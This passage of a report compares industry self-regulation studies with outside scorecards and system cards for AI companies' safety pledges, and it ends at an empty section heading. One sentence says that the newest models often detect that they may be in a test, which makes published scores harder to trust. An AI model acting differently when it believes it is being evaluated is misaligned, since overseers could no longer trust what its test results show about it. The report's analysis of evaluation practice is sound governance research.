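Outside monitoring can make companies more likely to keep a voluntary promise. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when those that had promised to police themselves went on to comply better with the law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

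Both findings make sense if a company under direct threat promises whatever will end the threat, while regular inspection gives a company a lasting reason to keep its word. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, although they had the most to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement. Their study was observational, so plants that made promises without being threatened may have followed through simply because they were better run.

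Customers can also monitor compliance. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) studied Chinese firms certified to standards set by ISO, the international standards body. The firms chose how fully to comply based on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He gave part of the credit to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also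 had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. AI has few leading developers too, but they compete fiercely.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The 2026 accord on AI calls for companies to hire their own external auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a change to this arrangement. The law required those audits, so the experiment is evidence about auditing, not voluntary pledges.

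Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required factories with high pollution potential to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the factory's air and water, and report the results. On paper, no auditor could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

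*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, factories and auditors all agreed that reports from pollution audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were clearly not taking all the samples.

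With the regulator's help, the economists ran a two-year trial on 473 factories. They picked about half at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Technicians from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
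4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the technicians'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system, and near the end of the trial technicians made unannounced visits to a sample of those too. Auditors there had reported that 93% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit, but 59% of the technicians' readings were over it. A suspicious 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the technicians'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

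The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and air pollution did not clearly change. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the economists capped extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

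Accurate audits changed conduct mainly where a bad report could lead the regulator to shut the factory down. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

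The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. Two years is too short to rule out that auditors and technicians would eventually have colluded. Still, in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

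### What the effective programmes had in common

| Programme | Who checked | What failure could cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution | The companies themselves | Embarrassment among peers | No faster improvement than at non-members |
| Responsible Care, accidents | The companies themselves | Legal claims and higher insurance costs | Fewer accidents, by an uncertain amount |
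| Nuclear institute | The industry's institute, backed by a regulator | A shutdown order | Highly successful, in Rees's judgement |
| Gujarat, old rules | An auditor the factory chose and paid | Little, since most reports showed compliance | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat, new rules | An assigned auditor, with surprise checks | Closure or loss of utilities for the worst polluters | About 80% fewer false reports; less pollution at the dirtiest factories |

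Responsible Care's members reported their emissions to the government every year and still improved no faster than other firms. Measurement was not enough by itself; someone also has to act on the results. Trade associations are badly placed to do this, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. King and Lenox suggested that penalties come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier, the press or campaign groups. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and judge compliance clearly and impartially.

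The only evidence for paying auditors independently comes from Gujarat, where other reforms were introduced at the same time. The evidence on threats is mixed. Having a regulator that could step in seems to have helped the nuclear institute, but Short and Toffel found that companies were less likely to keep promises they had made under an explicit threat. Regular inspection backed by possible penalties fits both results better than a one-off ultimatum. The programmes in the table differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show that any single condition is essential.

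Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry was telling critics that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every participant needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King, citing a federal report, wrote that his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme. A weak voluntary programme can therefore become stricter after outsiders expose its weaknesses, but here it took 16 years.

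### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Technicians can measure a factory's emissions directly, and two who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. Nobody can directly measure the chance that an AI model will help someone cause a catastrophe, so testers measure substitutes, such as scores on biology questions, and they disagree about what those scores mean for real danger. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible".

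Surprise checks like those in Gujarat could still catch some failures in AI testing. For example, a second team could repeat a developer's test on the same model to check the published score. But Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and were failing to report it, whereas an AI developer may accurately report the results of a poor test. Independent checks therefore help most with policy-practice decoupling and much less with means-ends decoupling.

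Counting accidents does not solve the problem. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study covered 304 serious accidents in almost 24,000 plant-years, and its main result was only weakly statistically significant. Observing ten AI developers for three years would provide 30 company-years of data. At the chemical plants' accident rate, the developers would have less than one accident between them on average, so a clean record would be likely whether or not their testing was any good.

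The effect of AI commitments is also hard to measure because few similar companies never signed one. King and Lenox could compare members with well over a thousand firms outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that in other concentrated industries almost every company joins at about the same time, which makes it hard to identify a programme's effect. Most leading Western AI developers likewise signed the White House or Seoul pledges within about a year of each other.

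## Outside scorecards of the White House and Seoul pledges

Outsiders have mostly graded the documents that AI companies publish, because nobody can measure the danger of an AI model as directly as a factory's emissions. On these scorecards, OpenAI and Anthropic consistently disclose the most about their safety work. The scorecards also show some clear failures, such as signatories that never wrote the safety framework they had promised at Seoul. The scorecards are much weaker evidence of how well any company tested its models.

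### Thirty indicators for the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the 2023 pledges. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. Three cover red-teaming: whether a company red-teams its models internally, whether it also uses outside experts, and whether the red-teaming covers every risk on the White House's list. Seven cover public reporting, including whether the company reports its safety evaluations.

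The researchers answered the 30 questions for each of the 16 signatories, making 480 judgements in all. They used only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. They read technical reports, model cards, policies and blog posts, and used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for documents they had missed. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. This fits the version of the pledge that eight companies signed in September 2023, which covered models more powerful than each company's own best model rather than the best on the market.

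A "yes" means the researchers found documents that met their standard. A "no" could mean that the company did nothing, did too little, or did the work without publishing anything about it. Only the commitment to public reporting obliged companies to publish.

In the results of the final version, published in October 2025, the average score is 53.3% and the median is 50%. Its abstract gives the average as 54%, and other versions give 52% or 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four points (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

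Two of the researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it settled on a score for each. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two scorers answering these yes-or-no questions at random, each choosing "yes" 53% of the time, would agree on about half of them. Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledges, which commit companies to such things as "advancing privacy" without defining what counts. With about seven disputed answers per company, a gap of one or two points between two companies, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, means little.

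The gaps between groups of companies are much larger. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

These two comparisons are nearly the same because all six members of the forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in July 2023. The only other company to sign that month, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. Membership itself also earned each company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points explain at most 7 percentage points of a 34-point gap. The scores don't show whether early signing caused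 any of the rest.

### What earned a point for red-teaming

Companies scored lower on red-teaming than they did overall, earning 35% of the available points on average. Seven got credit for internal red-teaming and eight for using outside testers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for covering all the promised risks. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce earned no red-teaming points.

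The full version of the paper has an appendix explaining each score, and the explanations show that the points depend little on the amount of testing. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but earned no points for them, because it had not shown that the internal exercises covered misuse, social risks and national security, or that the external ones were organized enough to count as a detailed programme. IBM had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models but gave too few details to earn the point. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned it for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023.

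The standard for covering all the risks also looks uneven. Google did not get the point because its report did not cover red-teaming of how models interact with other systems and use tools. Amazon did not get it for the same reason and because it showed no testing for self-replication. Anthropic got the point, although its entry mentions national security, trust and safety, and CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) but neither tool use nor self-replication. Anthropic may have deserved the point, since another entry credits it with evaluating whether its model could replicate on its own, but the reason given for awarding it covers less than Google and Amazon would have needed to show.

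All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five got credit for publishing safety evaluations, and five for publishing adversarial test results. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for both. Some of the others published part of what the researchers wanted. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, for example, reported safety evaluations but no results on CBRN risks. As in the chemical industry, companies most reliably kept the part of the promise that also served their business.

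### How a total score can mislead

Four of the 30 indicators concern provenance, which means marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can tell where they came from. Some signatories' flagship models produce neither audio nor images, so the researchers gave those companies all four points automatically.

Inflection has 11 of 30 points, or 36.7%, but it received four of them automatically because it had nothing to do about provenance. Without the provenance questions, it has 7 of 26 points, or 26.9%. Adobe also has 11 points, but it earned its four for provenance by building tools that label images and check the labels. The adjustment matters less near the top of the ranking. Anthropic also received the four automatic points, and its score falls only from 80.0% to 76.9%.

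Provenance has the highest average of any commitment, at 92.2%, partly because of automatic points. But the eight companies that do make audio or visual models still averaged about 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. This supports the finding of "one study", repeated in the *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update (*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)), that companies kept their promises on provenance best.

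The lowest-scoring commitment has a similar problem. The final version of the paper puts the average score for the security of model weights at 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Judging by the appendix to the full version, Palantir accounts for the difference. It received all three points for protecting its weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Those points raise the 16 companies' combined score from 8 of a possible 48 (17%) to 11 (22.9%). Palantir's own total appears as both 47% and 36.7% for the same reason. The 17% average is the better measure of what companies disclosed about their security.

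The larger problem with using the total score to judge testing is that only five of the 30 indicators cover red-teaming or the publication of safety test results. The others cover subjects such as child protection, bug bounties and worker training. A company could therefore match OpenAI's 83.3% without earning a point on any of the five testing indicators.

### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

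The central Seoul pledge, to publish a document by a deadline, is easier to check. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had published a safety framework four months after the summit, and 13 others had promised one. Most of the rest waited until the deadline was close. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in early February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then and released its final version in August.

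METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and did much to popularize safety frameworks, keeps an index of them called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the index listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then.

| Status in December 2025 | Signed at the Seoul summit | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
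| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM had summarized its existing rules for managing AI but had not included a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Two of the companies that had published no framework, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

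The largest American developers all produced the framework, although xAI finished late. Three of the six companies without one are Chinese, and the others are French, Emirati and American. Mistral's failure is the hardest to excuse, because it had promised a framework and kept releasing new models without one.

Publishing a framework was only part of the Seoul pledge. On 19 February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, released a tracker of the commitments. Its press release, reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), states that most of the 16 original signatories had not met every part of the pledge, and names Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta had published a framework two weeks earlier, so a company could meet the deadline and still fall short on content.

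### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, graded the content of all 12 frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scores them on 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept for each type of danger. A company might express this limit as a number of deaths for biological weapons or as economic damage for hacking.

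The graders scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that partly covers it gets 25%, and only an exemplary one gets 100%. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

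Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Although the paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, G42's third place is still the least trustworthy result.

These percentages are less bad than they look, because the criteria describe an ideal taken from industries that have managed catastrophic risk for decades, and nobody expected a young industry to score near 100%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. Most companies could therefore have promised much more without waiting for better science.

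That is less true of risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and choosing measurements that would show when a model was near one. Even a combination of the best provisions scored only 39% there, and it was the weakest area for the industry as a whole. The Seoul pledge depends heavily on such thresholds.

Companies scored lowest on the measures that matter most for testing. None scored above 10% on committing to a process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already listed, and no company made that commitment in full. No company promised to use red-teamers' findings to revise its account of how its models could cause harm. Most frameworks covered two to four areas of danger, usually without explaining why the company had left others out. A developer could therefore follow such a framework fully without ever looking for a danger that turns out to be important.

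A good score does not mean a company keeps its promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Companies also earn credit for having a threshold, even one so high that a dangerous model would pass. The scores go out of date quickly. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions, starting with 3.0 in February 2026.

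Meta's score depends heavily on which evidence is counted. Stelling and colleagues' study, which considered only companies' written promises, placed Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments and describes how a model might contribute to a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, a website that also counted research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

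### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year on their policies and conduct. The fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing.

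Staff at the institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey about matters that are rarely public, such as ties between developers and their outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside reviewers then graded the evidence. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs a centre for AI governance at Oxford.

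The 37 indicators organize the evidence but are not scored individually. Each reviewer gave every company one letter grade per assigned area and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area and then averaged the six areas. It does not publish the individual grades. Readers who disagree with a particular point cannot recalculate a company's total, as they can with Wang and colleagues' scores.

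No company scored higher than C+ overall. The risk assessment grades are the most relevant to the pledges because they cover tests that companies had carried out on their flagship models, rather than tests they had promised.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Reviewers' comments on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Strong tests of misalignment and of the ability to do AI research alone; no independent audit |
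| OpenAI | C | C+ | Widest coverage of risks; some outside testing finished only after broad internal use |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Less detail in model cards; no formal audit |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | More internal and external tests; none for manipulation |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Little to assess |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | Little to assess |
| xAI | F | D- | "Gaping holes", including no data on AI research ability |
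| DeepSeek | F | F | Little to assess |
| Mistral | F | F | Little to assess |

OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text. A C+ corresponds to 2.3.

The six risk assessment indicators cover tests for dangerous abilities, how hard the testers tried to bring those abilities out, trials with people, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. Even the leaders did poorly on two of these. None had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. One reviewer also criticized the companies for defining dangerous abilities too narrowly and never explaining how they chose which risks to test for. SaferAI had found the same fault in the frameworks.

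Compared with the previous edition, in winter 2025, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell and only Meta's rose. The reviewers complained that the four leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause development. But the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer, so a small change in a grade may reflect the changed method as much as a change in the company.

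The institute is also an advocacy group. Its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company that tests its models thoroughly could still score badly on both indicators.

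Both indicators belong to information sharing, so they should not have affected the grades for risk assessment. The institute's outlook has more influence on the overall grade, because existential safety counts for a sixth of it. Six of the nine companies got an F in that category. A developer that thinks such risks are exaggerated could reasonably object that the institute was grading its opinions. Mistral's leaders have often played these risks down, and the reviewers held that against the company. Yet Mistral also got an F for risk assessment. It had not answered the survey, and the reviewers found almost nothing in its public documents about tests for dangerous abilities.

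The campaigning probably affects how harsh the grades are more than which companies come first. SaferAI and Wang et al. also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, using different evidence and much more explicit rules.

### When a missing document is evidence

The three scorecards judge different things, so their numbers are not comparable with one another. A company's position within each is more informative.

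| Company | White House pledges, to end of 2024 | Content of framework, 2025 | Safety Index, risk assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D- |
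| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

All three scorecards depend on what companies choose to publish. Public material is good evidence of whether a company kept a promise to publish something. Mistral, for example, promised to publish a framework and did not, and unpublished work could not fulfill that promise. A missing account of red-teaming is weaker evidence of a broken promise, because signatories of the White House pledge promised to do the red-teaming but had to publish only some of the results. Salesforce, for example, may have tested its models more thoroughly than companies that outscored it.

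The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Scorecards can therefore underrate a company that tests well but discloses little out of legal caution, and overrate one that has a well-written policy nobody follows.

The scorecards are least able to detect a test that a company ran but designed badly. Northmere, the invented developer whose biologists spent five days asking a model textbook questions, would probably have earned a point for external red-teaming because it used independent experts in an organized exercise and described what they did.

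Scorecards make it harder for companies to define compliance for themselves. Eight signatories had published their own accounts of how they were keeping the White House pledges, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of their claims. Meta argued that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies. The researchers gave no credit for this because the commitment was to share more than was already public. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

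Public grades may also put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues cite Lauren Kogen's study of an older index that ranks technology companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen used internal documents and interviews with companies and campaigners, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. Critics could use scorecards in the same way to hold AI companies to their promises. But a company can also raise its score by writing a better policy without changing its tests, and Stelling and colleagues warn that public grading may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation.

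Wang and colleagues proposed that companies report publicly, six months after signing a pledge, on what they had done about each commitment and explain what they had changed because of the pledge. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its commitments to its actions.

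## What companies publish about their own tests

A system card is usually the only detailed account of a company's safety tests that outsiders can read. To judge whether the testing was substantive, a reader needs to know what the testers did, how the scores compare with something familiar, and what result would have led the company to call the model dangerous. In spring 2025, even the most detailed cards covered these points unevenly, and none specified what would have changed the company's conclusion. Some later cards include results that reflect badly on the company, but some published scores are harder to trust because the newest models often detect that they may be in a test.

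### The STREAM checklist

For years developers had no common standard for reporting safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed one for tests of chemical and biological danger. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, but not red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people.

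| Part of the report | What STREAM asks the company to state |
|---|---|
| Threat | Which danger the test concerns, what result would point towards or away from it, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders scored the answers, and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
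| Performance | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did on the same test, or another yardstick if experts could not take it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A company can keep a sensitive detail secret and still get credit if an outside party confirms it.

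STREAM assesses reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a poor test, but readers would at least be able to see that the test was poor. To meet the criteria, Northmere, the invented developer with the 400 textbook questions, would have had to disclose that its filters were on, publish a typical question and state what score it would have found concerning.

### Three reports from spring 2025

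*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological dangers, and their reports were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to compare.

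Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, though only one did the first round on Gemini, and all three then settled disagreements together. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing. All three had helped to write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so a low score means that information was missing from a report, not that the company broke a rule it knew about.

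| Report | Criteria met at least in part | Useful detail it gave | Detail it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on long-form biology questions | Expert scores on a virology test; a clear account of how OpenAI had changed the protocol test | Margin of error on the virology test; what an easier answer format did to its scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Expert scores on the virology test; thresholds for individual tests | Margin of error on the virology test; a sample from a private 33-question test on biological weapons |
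| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Margin of error on the virology test | Expert scores |

The three reports combined did much better than any one alone. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. Each company could therefore have improved its report by copying from the other two, often by adding a detail as simple as the number of test questions.

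No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, described elicitation in full, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic wrote that its 33 questions covered "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but a reader could not tell whether the questions tested knowledge of facts anyone could look up or the kind of planning an attacker would need.

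Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic scored one of its Sonnet models at 0.21 on some AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Meta correctly concluded from its own hacking tests that a model was not dangerous, but the tests had not shown this. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

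Reed and colleagues looked at one kind of test in three reports from a few months of 2025, and they concede that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### From a score to a safety claim

OpenAI's report on o3 relates its findings to a risk threshold, a step that is usually missing. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. That ability would have put o3 in the "High" risk category of OpenAI's safety framework, so OpenAI was claiming that o3 did not yet have it.

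The published evidence was o3's results on four sets of questions about biology and laboratory troubleshooting. On one set, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, where scores have little room left to rise. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

The conclusion does not follow from these results alone, and OpenAI did not explain how it got from the scores to "on the cusp". It could have argued that a novice with expert advice would still fail for lack of practical skill, or named a score that would have counted as "High". OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for itself in advance, so it may have had a good reason, but a reader of the card could not check it.

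One of the four tests also failed to show an improvement. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the nonprofit SecureBio, asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one right answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so anyone relying on the system card would have thought that o3 was no better at this than o1. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires every right answer and no wrong ones. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the system card came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring the accepted method.

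The other two companies left similar gaps. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but reported results only from six multiple-choice tests, without expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model in the same report as Opus 4, was below its threshold of concern for biological weapons. It listed thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which of them had led to this conclusion.

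Companies' reports on hacking were also inconsistent. Google's models scored low enough to make its reassurance plausible. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking exercises, yet its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. OpenAI did not say what share would have been sufficient.

Better explanations would not have helped much if the tests measured the danger poorly. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight developers had published about biological risk. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the publicly described benchmarks were saturated or close to it. Some also imitated the real task poorly. One requires models to find errors planted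 in published laboratory protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The two reviewers thought that a low score on these benchmarks was reassuring but a high score was ambiguous, because questions on a screen do not test manual laboratory skill or whether an attacker could get access to a laboratory. A model could beat the experts and still be of limited use to an amateur. But the reviewers doubted that this objection settled the matter, since virologists do not consider manual skill clearly the main obstacle and many people already have access to suitable equipment.

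Ambiguous results like these can justify caution, but they are a poor basis for telling the public that a model is safe. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help amateurs build weapons. Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified, even though they did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could provide such help.

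### Reasons for withholding detail

Some secrecy is sensible. An attacker could learn something from a full description of a biological weapons test, and the White House pledge let companies leave out dangerous results. If a company publishes test questions, later models may learn the answers in training, which would ruin the test. Details of how a company elicited a model's capabilities may be commercially valuable or help people who want to misuse the model. Companies may also be reluctant to commit to thresholds in advance because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together while the science is young. These explanations come mainly from Reed and colleagues, who offered them as possible reasons and suggested ways to address most of them, such as publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed.

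Companies sometimes omit details that would pose little danger if published. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some of them with Claude's help. It defined "significant additional risk" as five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. Ho and Berg pointed out that this threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Publishing it would hardly have helped anyone acquire a weapon. Ho and Berg also noted that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work.

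### Late and missing reports

Companies have also released models without a report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. Google published a short first version of the card in mid-April. The fuller version that Reed and his co-authors scored is dated 27 June, three months after the launch.

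OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card in late August.

Because of the delays, people were using the models before outsiders could examine the safety case, though this does not show that Google or xAI skipped any tests. The White House pledge covered "significant" new public releases but set no deadline, so Google could treat an experimental model as temporarily exempt and OpenAI could decide which models counted as frontier. Lauren Edelman described employers deciding what "discrimination" meant in much the same way.

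Other developers published even less. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had tested for biological risk. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment led by Stanford researchers, found that companies became less open over the same period. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies that disclose little, so the fall overstates how much individual companies changed. The index also covers training data, computing power and the effects of models in use, so even a score as high as IBM's reveals little about a company's tests for catastrophic risk.

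### The reports of late 2026

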